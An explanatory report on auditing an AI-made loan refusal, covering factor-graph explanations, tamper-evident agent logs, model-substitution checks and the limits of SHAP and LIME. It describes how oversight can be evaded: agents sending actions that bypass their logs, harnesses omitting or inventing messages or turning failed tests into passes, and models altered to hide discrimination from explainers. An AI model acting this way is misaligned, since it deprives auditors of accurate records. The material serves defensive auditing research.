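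The main example is a small network about lung disease. A patient has an abnormal X-ray and doesn't have tuberculosis, and the question is whether she has lung cancer. In this network, the X-ray shows only that she probably has one disease or the other. Because she doesn't have tuberculosis, cancer becomes much more likely. The explanation presents these inferences as two steps. A list of findings would include "no tuberculosis" as a reason to suspect cancer, which makes little sense without the X-ray.

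The program also decides when to present two arguments together, by comparing their joint effect with the product of their separate effects. Sevilla and colleagues illustrate this with an outcome that happens only if two coins both land heads, so its initial probability is 1/4. Learning that one coin landed heads multiplies the odds by 3, which raises the probability to 1/2. Treating the second coin as a separate argument would multiply the odds by 3 again and give 3/4, although two heads make the outcome certain. The program therefore reports the two coins as one argument. In A-17, it would list the missed payment and the debt ratio separately in the first version. In the second, where the product is 6 and the joint ratio is 2.67, it would combine them if the gap exceeded what the bank allowed.

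Each step gets a label based on how much it changes the log-odds. A change of more than 0.1 is labelled "weakly", more than 0.5 "moderately" and more than 1 "strongly", while "certainly" starts at 10. In A-17, the missed payment would make default "strongly" more likely, and the debt ratio would make it "moderately" more likely. The labels are coarse enough that, with natural logarithms, "strongly" covers everything from tripling the odds to multiplying them by 20,000, so the applicant's letter should probably give the number as well.

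### How good are the explanations?

Sevilla and colleagues describe the formula for the effect of each step as purely heuristic. To check it, they ran 200 random queries on each of seven networks with up to 37 variables and compared the results with those of ordinary message passing. The two methods ranked the probabilities similarly, with rank correlations of at least 0.92. But the average error was between 0.07 and 0.14, and the heuristic method tended to exaggerate the strength of arguments. A-17's score is only 0.05 above the threshold, so an error of 0.07 or more could put it below. Factor arguments are better for describing a decision than for recalculating it, so the record should keep the exact calculation beside the text.

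The method also slows down as networks grow, because the number of possible routes rises steeply. Sevilla and colleagues recommend it for networks of about 20 variables.

They then asked people to judge explanations drawn from the lung-disease network. The 25 participants were researchers and developers in computing and engineering, not doctors, and seven had never heard of Bayesian networks. They left four people out of the analysis for misunderstanding the task or rushing through it. Each participant saw two of three scenarios, with three explanations of each. The baseline explanation only reported how the probability had changed. An earlier method, called incremental, sorted the evidence into findings that supported the change and findings that didn't.

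| | Baseline | Incremental | Factor arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to follow (1 to 5) | 3.63 | 2.93 | 3.83 |
| Helped understanding (1 to 5) | 3.24 | 3.15 | 4.10 |
| Votes for most helpful | 9 | 5 | 27 |

The advantage in understanding was statistically significant, but the small lead over the baseline in ease wasn't. In a question about combining methods, 19 of 36 answers favoured using factor arguments together with the baseline. Some participants found the step-by-step text too detailed.

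These results are encouraging, but they measure whether people *felt* they understood. Nobody asked the participants to predict what would happen if a finding changed, or to spot a wrong explanation. The factor arguments also came with extra arrows on the diagram, and most participants said the visual aids helped, so the arrows may account for part of the factor arguments' lead. A better test would be whether a loan applicant could work out from the explanation that correcting the payment record would reverse the refusal.

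### When the graph makes the decision

In the example so far, the bank's system calculates its score by multiplying the factors, so the graph is part of the decision itself, like the rules in the program by Das and colleagues. Leaving the missed payment out of the graph therefore gives exactly the score that the system would have given without it.

A language model could supply inputs to such a system without making the decision. It might read the applicant's employment contract and enter "stable job: yes", and the factor graph would then calculate the score. The graph shows how that entry affected the score, but not how the language model read the contract. If the model missed a clause saying that the job ends in December, the score would be wrong even though the graph calculated it correctly from the entry.

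The bank might also want to ask a language model to estimate the ratios for a new type of loan with no payment history. The arithmetic would be the same, but a ratio of 3 that came from 80,000 loans deserves more trust than a ratio of 3 that a model suggested.

### When the graph is fitted to another model

Now suppose that version 4.1 is a neural network and the bank later builds a factor graph to match its outputs. Their outputs never differ by more than 0.01 on the 10,000 past loans in the test data. The bank might want to put the graph in A-17's record as the explanation of the score.

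The agreement shows that the graph predicts the network well for people like those in the test data, but not that it gives each fact its proper share. Suppose everyone in the test data with a missed payment also had a high debt ratio, and vice versa. A graph with ratios of 3 and 2 would then fit exactly as well as one with ratios of 6 and 1, if the prior and the other entries were adjusted to match. The table compares the two graphs on A-17.

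| | Ratios 3 and 2 | Ratios 6 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| All three facts | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Debt ratio left out | 0.143 | 0.25 |
| Missed payment left out | 0.10 | 0.053 |

According to the second graph, the applicant's debts made no difference. Someone has to run the network on an altered application, with the missed payment but without the high debts, to find out which graph is right. If missed payments and high debts always occur together in the test data, the data can't show which graph is right, however many loans it includes.

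A disagreement between the graph and the network is therefore more informative than another match. If the fitted graph predicts a much lower score but the network still returns 0.25, the graph is wrong about the debts. A match means only that the graph has passed one test, and the next altered application may still expose a fault.

With only three yes-or-no facts, the bank could test all eight combinations. A graph that matched the network on all eight would correctly predict the effect of any change to these inputs, which may be all that the applicant needs. It still wouldn't show how the network reaches its scores. The network might combine weights, as the graph does, or it might have memorised eight answers. To find out, the bank would have to look inside the network, for instance with an attribution graph. Real credit models have far more inputs, many of them continuous, so nobody can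 test every combination.

Repeating the fit doesn't resolve this either. Conti, Daka and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence*, examine a related problem with LIME and SHAP, two methods that score how much each input mattered to a model. Both involve chance, so their scores can differ between runs. Conti and colleagues treat a statement such as "the missed payment and the debt ratio are the relevant facts" as a hypothesis and count how many runs select exactly those facts. Their default prior for a pair of facts is 1/4, or odds of 1/3. If 90 of 100 runs select the pair, the odds rise from 1/3 to 9, which is a weight of evidence of about 4.75 bits.

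The hypothesis can come from an outside source, such as expert knowledge, or from the average of the method's own runs. In the second case, Conti and colleagues argue that the weight of evidence grows without limit as the variation between runs disappears. Their proof assumes that the scores vary independently and that they add up to one, but both can hold only if the scores don't vary at all. The conclusion is easy to accept without the proof, because a method that always selects the same facts always confirms its own average, even if those facts are the wrong ones. Conti and colleagues therefore call this *stability* and distinguish it from *alignment* with an outside reference.

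The same distinction applies to a fitted factor graph. If the bank fits it ten times and always gets ratios of 3, 2 and 1/2, the fitting procedure is stable, but the network may still work differently from the graph. A-17's record should label the graph as fitted, list the altered applications on which the bank compared it with the network, and give the largest disagreement found.

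## How can an auditor tell whether a log is complete and unaltered?

An auditor who recalculates A-17's score from a factor graph still depends on the bank's log for the three facts. Somebody could have altered the entries after the applicant complained, or the software could have left one out when it wrote the log. Cryptography is a good defence against later alterations but does very little about entries that were never written.

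### Hash chains, signatures and checkpoints

In a *hash chain*, the software calculates a hash of each log entry and copies it into the next entry, so each hash depends on all the entries before it. The table shows three entries for A-17, with invented hashes shortened to four characters.

| Entry | Content | Hash of previous entry | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 facts retrieved | 0000 | 7f3a |
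| 2 | Score 0.25 | 7f3a | c21e |
| 3 | Refused | c21e | 94b6 |

Suppose an employee changes the score in entry 2 to 0.35, so that the refusal no longer looks like a close call. The hash of entry 2 becomes 58d0, but entry 3 still contains the old hash, c21e, and a checking program reports the mismatch. To hide the change, the employee could put 58d0 into entry 3 and recalculate entry 3's hash, which might now be e07d. The chain would be consistent again, and nothing in it would show that the last hash used to be 94b6.

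*Digital signatures* make this harder. The logging software signs each entry with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. An employee without the secret key can't sign the rewritten entries, but the bank can, because it holds the key. Rewriting by the bank can be detected if it regularly sends its latest hash to another party as a *checkpoint*. An auditor who gets 94b6 from that party will know that a chain ending in e07d is not the original.

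| Attack | Exposed by |
|---|---|
| Changing, deleting or reordering earlier entries | Hash chain |
| Changing or deleting the last entry | Checkpoint made after that entry |
| Rewriting the chain without the secret key | Signatures |
| Rewriting the chain with the secret key | Checkpoint held by another party |
| Showing different chains to two auditors | Checkpoint that both auditors can see |
| Never writing an entry | None of these |

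In the fifth attack, each chain is valid on its own, so neither auditor notices anything wrong. *NovaFabric* (2026), a design for recording what agents do, defends against this by having several independent witnesses sign each checkpoint before a reader accepts it.

### Two designs from 2026

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a prototype that combines these methods to log each action of an agent. Each entry records the proposed action, the policy check, any human approval, what ran, what changed, and the sources, software versions and delegation behind the action. After every 100 entries, the software hashes the entries in pairs, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains for the batch. It publishes a hash based on this one on a blockchain as a checkpoint. To prove that an entry belongs to a batch, the bank would need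 to disclose only that entry and about seven hashes, so it could show an auditor A-17 without revealing other applicants' data.

The researchers tried each kind of tampering at ten places in an artificial log of 10,000 events. The hash chain alone caught nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions, missing only the two at the last entry. Batching caught those two as well, and the published checkpoints exposed all ten attempts to present a second version of the log.

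The typical event took 48 microseconds to record, compared with 20 for plain logging, and used 512 bytes instead of 272. Roughly one event in a hundred took about 30 milliseconds, because the software also had to seal and sign a batch. Checkpoints for 100,000 events would cost an estimated $2.30 on a cheap network built on top of Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Bindschaedler and colleagues say a timestamping service may be simpler and cheaper if both sides already trust it. They recommend a public blockchain for organisations that haven't agreed on a neutral party.

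Each checkpoint protects only the entries before it. At one event per second, an intruder who took over the system could rewrite up to 100 seconds of unpublished entries and write false ones from then on.

Abak (2026), in *AIREP*, concentrates on what each entry is evidence of. The protocol has four types of record:

- A *decision* record reports what the system decided.
- A *control* record reports that one component sent an instruction or that another received it.
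- An *execution* record reports what a component did.
- An *effect* record reports what someone observed afterwards.

The last line of A-17's original log is "Notice sent". This could mean that the lending system told the letter service to send the notice, or that the letter service sent it. In AIREP, the first would be a control record and the second an execution record, and neither would show that the letter arrived. The two records also contain hashes of the authorised and executed actions, so an auditor could detect if the service had reported sending a different letter from the one authorised.

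Abak sorts records into three classes by how well they are protected. The lowest requires only a consistent format and hashes, which a forger could also produce. The middle class requires a signature from a key the auditor accepts. The highest also requires an independent witness to have signed the latest hash in the chain. The auditor needs a reason to believe the witness is independent, because one organisation could hold both keys. Even a record in the highest class may be false. AIREP is still experimental, and Abak hasn't measured its speed or storage use.

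### An unaltered log can leave things out

Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not one of their goals, because the recorder can't protect an event that never reaches it. Zhao examines what this means for an auditor testing a claim about many actions. There are three possible verdicts:

- *Contradicted*: the records establish that at least one action broke the policy.
- *Supported*: the records show that they cover every action and that each one complied.
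- *Undecidable*: the records establish neither, and the auditor names the missing record.

Zhao illustrates the verdicts with a hypothetical firm that claims a person approves every external email its agent sends. The auditor narrows the claim to emails with attachments sent in March 2026. Each of these emails must have a prior approval that names the recipient and the attachment. The agent writes one log, an authorisation server records the approvals, and a mail gateway records every delivery.

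One email has a confirmation from the agent's chat window, but the server's complete log contains no approval for it. That email alone contradicts the claim. For another email, the server's log for the relevant hour is lost, so the auditor can't tell whether anyone approved it.

The agent's signed log also lists three emails, but the gateway recorded four. All the log's signatures and hashes are valid. The agent may have sent the fourth email by a route that bypassed its log, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The verdict on this email is undecidable until another record shows who sent it.

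Without the gateway, the auditor wouldn't know that there was a fourth email. Zhao proves that a log written only by the audited party can never support a claim that every action complied. The proof compares two possible histories. In the first, the agent sends emails *a* and *b* with approval and logs both. In the second, it also sends *c* without approval and doesn't log it. The log is the same in both, so an auditor who reads only the log must reach the same verdict. That verdict has to be "undecidable", because "supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first.

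The same argument applies however many emails the log contains, because there could always be one more. Signatures and checkpoints don't help, because an email that the agent never logged doesn't affect them. An auditor therefore needs a record that someone else keeps and that the agent can't bypass when it takes a relevant action. Zhao assumes that these outside records are accurate and that the audited party can't alter them.

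The bank's claim that a clerk reviews every refusal needs similar support. Suppose another company prints and posts all the bank's refusal letters. If that company posted 41 letters for a batch in which the bank logged 40 refusals, the auditor would know to look for a missing entry. Matching figures would be some evidence that the log was complete, but not that a clerk had reviewed the refusals. The credit agency's record of what it sent could also reveal a fourth fact that the bank's system received but didn't log.

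### A test with false logs

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with coding agents. The software that runs such an agent, called a *harness*, passes messages between the language model and its tools and writes the log. The researchers added a hash chain to a harness called aider and made it write false logs in 28 runs. In 14 it omitted the model's reply, and in the other 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The hash chain was valid in all 28 because nobody changed the entries after the harness wrote them.

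The researchers also kept a second log outside the harness. One program recorded every message to and from the model, and another recorded the processes that started and the files that changed. They found all 28 falsehoods by comparing the two logs, checking for messages that appeared only in the outside log and text that appeared only in the harness's log.

This was the easiest test, because the researchers knew what they had falsified. In a harder test, they fixed the comparison rules before running three harnesses with a different company's model. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. An earlier test on 115 unaltered logs produced 37 false alarms. The researchers reduced these to one by adding exceptions, some of which they wrote after reading those logs.

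The outside log also revealed a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, rejects a reply in which the model makes several tool calls at once, and records neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 of its logs were missing tool calls, though each looked complete.

Reading a log carefully was a poor substitute for checking it against a second log. Dai and colleagues gave altered and unaltered logs to three AI models and to groups of three people, and took each group's majority vote as its answer.

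| Reader | Altered logs flagged | Unaltered logs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| People | 37% | 10% |

An outside log of messages records the messages between the model and the harness, but their contents may be untrue. In another experiment, the harness changed a failed software test to a pass before the result reached the model or the log, so the log contained the false result. Only the record of processes exposed the change, because the operating system had reported that the test failed. If a model at the bank wrote "I checked that the file belongs to this applicant", an outside log of messages could prove that the model wrote the sentence but not that it did the check.

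The bank could also alter the outside log if it ran that log itself. In the harder test, the researchers compared their outside log with the model provider's copies of all 708 calls, and every call matched. They tested only five harnesses on coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so longer or different work might produce other gaps. They also examined 16 agent frameworks, and none keeps a log that an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

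### People who keep the records

*Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025), which Brandes cites, surveyed people in 21 countries who worked with or managed algorithmic systems. The results give good reason to keep records. Of the 100 respondents, 58 said that record-keeping had changed their organisation, and 50 of those called the changes positive. Some said employees had become more careful with customers' details or took documentation more seriously.

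However, 23 respondents said that employees had resisted or tried to evade record-keeping. The staff who changed records in bulk before an audit did so to meet their performance targets. One respondent blamed employees' difficulty with the technology, so not all evasion was dishonest. Brandes's summary of the survey suggests that several respondents described falsification, but Chappidi and colleagues list it only as something employees may do and don't report how many respondents had seen it. The respondents came from an online platform and described their own workplaces, so the figures can't show how common evasion is elsewhere.

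Checkpoints would help against the bulk changes, because the temporary versions would not match the hashes from before the audit. They wouldn't reveal a false entry, such as a clerk at the bank ticking "I reviewed all three facts" without opening the file, because the chain would preserve the statement as the clerk made it. The auditor would need another record, such as one from the document system showing whether anyone had opened the file.

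### Which model ran?

A-17's record lists the credit model as version 4.1, but the bank's own software wrote that label. If the bank keeps a copy of the model and a hash of its file, an auditor can confirm that the copy is unchanged and run it on the three facts. A score other than 0.25 would show that something was wrong, but a matching score would only weakly support the label, because version 4.0 might give the same result. The auditor should therefore rerun many logged applications, including some on which the two versions differ.

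A language model that the bank rents from another company, perhaps to read employment contracts, is harder to check. The provider can save money by secretly using a smaller model or a compressed version of the one it advertises. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a study by Gao and colleagues in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave answers that didn't statistically match those of the original models.

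*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) checks the model by recomputing its output. A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and usually chooses each one partly at random. The random numbers come from a starting value called a *seed*, so an auditor with the same model, settings and seed can predict nearly every token. In the paper's tests, over 98 per cent matched. Even an honest provider's output doesn't match completely, because different machines round numbers slightly differently. The method measures how far each mismatch is from the auditor's prediction and averages this over many tokens.

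With 300 tokens, the method distinguished a heavily compressed model from the original almost perfectly. Subtler changes typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The provider has no extra computing to do, but the auditor has to run the model over the whole text and needs its parameters, which many companies keep secret. If the bank's model answered only "stable job: yes", one decision would have far too few tokens to check, so the auditor would have to combine many decisions.

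A second method from Karvonen and colleagues detected the heavily compressed model from as few as two tokens, so it would suit short answers. It requires the provider to save a compact fingerprint of the model's internal activity as it runs. The fingerprint shows only that the right model processed the text, not that the model wrote it, because a provider could invent an answer and then run the model over it to produce a valid fingerprint.

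*Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) points out that a provider could serve customers with a cheap model and use the advertised one only when an auditor asks for a fingerprint. It proposes that the provider commit to a hash of the fingerprints before it knows which ones the auditor will request.

A *zero-knowledge proof* gives a stronger guarantee. It shows mathematically that a provider ran a particular computation correctly, without revealing the model's parameters, but generating it can be impractically slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that took about 44 minutes to prove a single token from a model with seven billion parameters. At that rate, proving a 300-token answer would take about nine days. Proofs for a small credit model should be much faster to generate, because there is far less computation to prove.

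Trusted hardware could avoid most of that work. A protected part of the processor signs a statement identifying the software it is running, and an auditor compares this with the published version. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest using such hardware for the component that handles an agent's tool calls, which would also make the log harder to bypass, but they leave this to future work and give no cost. The auditor would still have to trust that nobody had stolen the hardware's signing key.

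Other tests need no cooperation from the provider. *One Token Is Enough* proposes asking a service the same everyday question many times and comparing the distribution of its one-token answers with that of the advertised model. *API-TAIL* (2026) also aims to detect substituted models. These tests examine the service only on the day they are run, so an auditor in 2028 couldn't use them to find out which model read the applicant's contract in September 2026.

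## Do input-importance scores identify what the model used?

Even after confirming that version 4.1 produced A-17's score, an auditor may not know how the model used the three facts. If version 4.1 is a neural network, it combines the inputs through thousands or millions of parameters, and no single parameter measures the effect of missed payments the way a likelihood ratio does in a factor graph. Records of such decisions therefore usually contain importance scores, one number for each input, which separate software calculates by probing the model. Researchers call this *feature attribution*.

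### Shapley values

The best-known scores come from game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a joint payoff among the players who produced it. SHAP, a method that Lundberg and Lee published in 2017, treats the inputs as players and the model's output as the payoff. The score of input *i* is a sum over every set *S* of the other inputs:

score(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

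Here *n* is the number of inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in the set *S*, and v(S) is the output when the model has only the inputs in *S*. The first bracket is the share of all possible orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. The second bracket is the change in output when *i* is added to *S*. The Shapley value of *i* is therefore the average change in output from adding *i*, taken over all orderings.

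In the version of A-17 where missed payments and high debts tend to occur together, perhaps because illness causes both, the chance of default is 0.129. The table shows how many bits the missed payment adds to the log-odds.

| Facts already known | Share of orders | Change from adding the missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | +1.585 |
| Debt ratio | 1/6 | +0.415 |
| Job | 1/6 | +1.585 |
| Debt ratio and job | 1/3 | +0.415 |

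The weighted sum is 1.000. In the factor graph, the debt ratio could contribute either 1 bit or −0.170 bits, an average of 0.415 bits. The job always contributes −1 bit. With independent factors, the order doesn't affect any fact's contribution, and the same three facts get different scores.

| | Missed payment | High debt ratio | Stable job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent factors | 1.585 | 1 | −1 | 1.585 |
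| Shared cause | 1.000 | 0.415 | −1.000 | 0.415 |

The 0.415 for the debt ratio is a correct average, but it would mislead the applicant into thinking that her debts count against her. Alongside the missed payment, they lower the estimate from 0.143 to 0.129. If she paid them off, the estimate would rise to 0.182. In this version, 20 per cent of defaulters and 5 per cent of people who repaid had a missed payment but low debts, which gives a ratio of 4.

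The calculation also grows quickly with the number of inputs. Three inputs have eight combinations, but 21 have more than two million, so software usually samples a few orders of the inputs. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025) used four orders for loan applications with 21 inputs, which took about 440 model runs per application.

### What replaces a missing input

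A factor graph can leave a fact out, but most neural networks need a value for every input. The software has to fill the gap with something, called the *baseline*. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe three common choices:

- the values of one fixed reference case
- values drawn from other cases, whatever the applicant's remaining facts are
- values typical of people who share her remaining facts

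Drawing from other cases can create applicants who could not exist, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years in the same job. Using people who share her remaining facts avoids this, but it can give a score to an input that the model ignores. If the model uses income but not postcode, knowing the postcode still changes the expected income and so the expected output. The two methods give the same scores only when the inputs are independent.

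For A-17, the bank might compare the applicant with a typical approved borrower, who has a clean record, low debts and a stable job. The table uses the shared-cause version again.

| Baseline | Missed payment | High debt ratio | Stable job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact unknown | 1.000 | 0.415 | −1.000 |
| Typical approved borrower | 2.319 | 0.319 | 0 |

The job now scores zero because the reference borrower also has one. It still matters, since without it the estimate would be 0.229 and the bank would refuse. Both rows are correct answers to different questions. Sarpong and Commey argue that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two attribution methods is correct until someone has chosen the question.

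### Methods that disagree

Practitioners had run into this problem well before 2026. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who worked with such scores. Twenty-one had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. One described a loan refusal in which bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

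Krishna and colleagues compared six methods, including SHAP and LIME, which fits a simple model to a model's outputs near one case. For a neural network that predicted reoffending from seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for several defendants. The methods tended to disagree more on data about 1,000 German loan applicants, which had twenty inputs, and more still on news articles, where each word was an input.

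In an online study, the researchers showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to choose. A bank that calculated scores with several methods could therefore put the most convenient set in A-17's record, and the reader would have no way to tell.

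### How to test a score

When input-importance scores disagree, some of them don't measure what the reader wants to know. Finding out which ones requires comparing the scores with the model's behaviour. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) replaces Jacovi and Goldberg's informal 2020 definition of faithfulness with two conditions. The scores must predict, within a stated tolerance, what happens when someone changes the inputs, and the changes must be of a kind that occurred during the model's training.

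In a *deletion test*, the tester removes the inputs with the highest scores and runs the model again. If the scores are accurate, the output should change more than it does after removing inputs with low scores. The test's main weakness is that removing inputs can leave the model with data unlike its training data. If the bank trained version 4.1 only on complete applications and then blanks out the debt ratio, the new output may reflect the network's erratic behaviour on unfamiliar data. Correlated inputs can also distort the result, because the model may recover the deleted fact from another input. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions* (2026) describes another flaw, in tests where an input's score sets the probability of keeping it. In these tests, a method that gives higher scores overall looks more faithful simply because it keeps more of the text.

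A *randomisation test* replaces the model's trained parameters with random numbers and checks whether the input-importance scores change. They should, because the randomised model has learned nothing. Adebayo and other researchers proposed such checks for image models in 2018. A scoring method that fails can't be describing what the model learned. Passing proves little, because the scores can change and still be wrong for both models.

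The third approach is to plant a known cause. The bank could train a copy of version 4.1 on data in which every defaulter's form carries the same meaningless branch code. If the copy relies on the code, faithful scores should rank it first. This is the only one of these tests where the tester knows the right answer in advance. However, a method that finds an obvious planted cue may still miss a subtle one.

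### Planted cues in X-rays

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted cues in hand and knee X-rays and in photographs of dogs. In one experiment, they pasted a hospital tag onto the hand X-rays of children who hadn't reached puberty and trained a network to estimate bone age. To confirm first that the network relied on the tag, they required that adding it to other X-rays move the prediction to the youngest group more than 85 per cent of the time, and less than 10 per cent of the time for an ordinary network.

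Four attribution methods produced maps of the important parts of each image. The researchers compared these with an ideal map showing only the tag, on a scale where two random images score close to 0 and identical ones score 1. The average similarity was between 0.65 and 0.81 for the network that relied on the tag, but it was still between 0.46 and 0.61 for the ordinary network, which ignored the tag. An auditor who saw the tag highlighted therefore couldn't conclude that the network had used it. When the cue was a blurred background, all four methods performed poorly.

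The researchers also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model for use. Without a warning about possible false cues, none of the groups clearly rejected the faulty models. With a warning, people who saw maps from SmoothGrad, one of the four methods, gave the faulty models a median rating of 3, compared with 4 from people who saw no explanation. The only group that rejected the faulty models, with a median of 2, used a different tool that tests for a concept the user names.

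*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, using a different measure, that some explanations may reveal a cue that nobody suspected. Adebayo and colleagues studied only images, so their figures don't apply to credit data. Their advice that auditors should test an input they suspect, rather than wait for it to show up in the scores, still seems to apply.

### Scores that hid discrimination

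Testing matters more if the organisation wants the scores to look harmless. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built models that discriminated completely and hid this from both methods. This worked because LIME and SHAP probe a model with artificial cases that often look unlike real ones.

One of the models used gender alone to decide whether the German loan applicants were good customers. After the model was altered to hide this, LIME gave the highest score to an input the original did not use, the loan rate as a share of income, for 91 per cent of the applicants in the test. SHAP failed to rank gender first for 85 per cent. The version altered to fool LIME made the same decision as the original for every applicant, but the version altered to fool SHAP did so for only 80 per cent.

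Although the experiment doesn't show that lenders do this, it shows that a bank's own SHAP scores are poor evidence that the bank doesn't discriminate. An auditor could better test for discrimination by changing only the applicant's gender in real applications and seeing whether the decisions change. These altered applications look much more like the ones the model normally handles than SHAP's generated inputs do, so this way of hiding discrimination should work less well on them.

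### What the scores can't establish

Importance scores can also mislead an honest bank. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines methods with two properties that their designers usually count as strengths. A *complete* method gives scores that add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline. When a model's inputs don't interact, a *linear* method gives each input the score it would get on its own. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's sensitivity to each input along a path from the baseline to the actual case.

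The theorem concerns questions about how the model behaves near one case, such as whether a lower debt ratio would reduce the estimate. For flexible models, including ordinary neural networks, no rule that uses only such scores is guaranteed to answer these questions better than guessing.

In the simplest example, two models use only one input, the debt ratio. Both return 0.25 for an applicant with a ratio of 45 per cent, and both average 0.15 over past applicants. A complete method has to give the debt ratio the whole difference, 0.10, as its score in each model. But around 45 per cent, the estimate might rise with debt in one model and fall in the other. The applicant wants to know how a small change to her own application would affect the estimate. The score doesn't show this because it compares her with people whose debt ratios are far from hers.

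There is no guarantee because every such rule fails on some model, but the rules might still work on the models people build in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of eight datasets, one of them about credit approval. They checked whether the scores showed which way to change an input and whether they showed if the model was sensitive to it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour on inputs close to the case being explained, such as LIME, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not on images.

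Their alternative is to test the model directly by running it. In one worked example with ten inputs and a limit on how steeply the output can change, about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90 per cent of sensitive models without false alarms. That takes very little computing for a small credit model. To answer the applicant's question, the bank needs only one run, with the lower debt ratio filled in.

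*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint, makes the related claim that no importance ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. If missed payments and high debts nearly always occur together, the bank could train version 4.1 twice and get two equally accurate models, one relying mainly on payments and the other on debts. Using the same ranking for both would misdescribe at least one of them. A computer has checked the proof, which guards against errors of logic but can't show that the assumptions fit a particular lender's data.

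### Scores for language models

Most of these results predate the use of large language models in lending. AlMarri and colleagues calculated SHAP values for four small open language models, which estimated loan repayment and two other financial outcomes from lists of facts. The values had little in common with those of LightGBM, a conventional model trained on the same data. On the loan task, the two sets of values agreed on the direction of an input's effect for about 60 per cent of inputs, compared with about 50 per cent by chance. This suggests that a bank can't reuse its old explanations when it replaces a credit model with a language model. But AlMarri and colleagues and *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) both use SHAP as the standard for judging other explanations and don't test SHAP itself.

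*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) tests whether SHAP's importance scores identify what a model used, though on 116 features inside a language model rather than on its inputs. The researchers changed each feature and measured the effect. SHAP's importance ranking correlated with the measured effects at about 0.26, a weak but real relationship. For direction, meaning whether a feature pushed the output up or down, SHAP's correlation was −0.05, which was indistinguishable from chance. The weights of a simple linear classifier did better on direction, with a correlation of 0.41.

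Input-importance scores are harder to interpret for language models than for credit scores, because a language model writes one token at a time and each new token becomes an input to the next. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a model translating "The dog is black" into French. The French words before "noir" help to predict it, but its meaning comes from the English word "black". On 120 general-knowledge questions, the model's own earlier tokens received 29 per cent of the total importance, and the question received 25 per cent.

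If the bank's language model wrote that the applicant's job ends in December, the scores might point mostly to the model's own sentence. An auditor who concluded that the employment contract hadn't mattered would be making what Nguyen calls the "self-attribution fallacy". To find which contract clause led to the sentence, the auditor has to hold the sentence fixed and score only the contract. The deletion test also has to keep the sentence fixed, so the tester removes parts of the contract and measures how probable the original sentence remains, rather than generating a new sentence, which would test something else.

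Newer methods try to trace influence through the model's earlier sentences back to the source. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) reports that one such method won all 40 deletion comparisons on two models with eight billion parameters, by 11 per cent on average. Because these comparisons were with other scores, they don't show how accurately any of the scores identifies what the model used.

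### Better uses, and a simpler alternative

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that organisations should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. If the bank calculates A-17's score with a factor graph or a short table of points, the record can hold the calculation, and nobody has to estimate which inputs mattered. A bank probably needs nothing else for a decision with three inputs. With hundreds of inputs, a complex model may predict default more accurately, but the bank would have to measure that gain before using it to justify an opaque model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* aims to extend the idea to language models by training them so that changes to their inputs or internal concepts have predictable effects.

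Slack and colleagues cite research showing that discrimination is hard to detect even in a fully transparent model when one variable is a proxy for another. A points table, for example, would show that postcode affects the score, but not that postcode is a proxy for ethnicity.

If a bank does use an opaque model, scores are most defensible when they are used to answer a narrow, written question. One such question is how to divide the difference between an applicant's estimate and that of a typical approved borrower among the inputs, and Shapley values are one reasonable way to answer it. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) concludes that language models can put such scores into words for credit decisions but shouldn't replace the method that calculates them.

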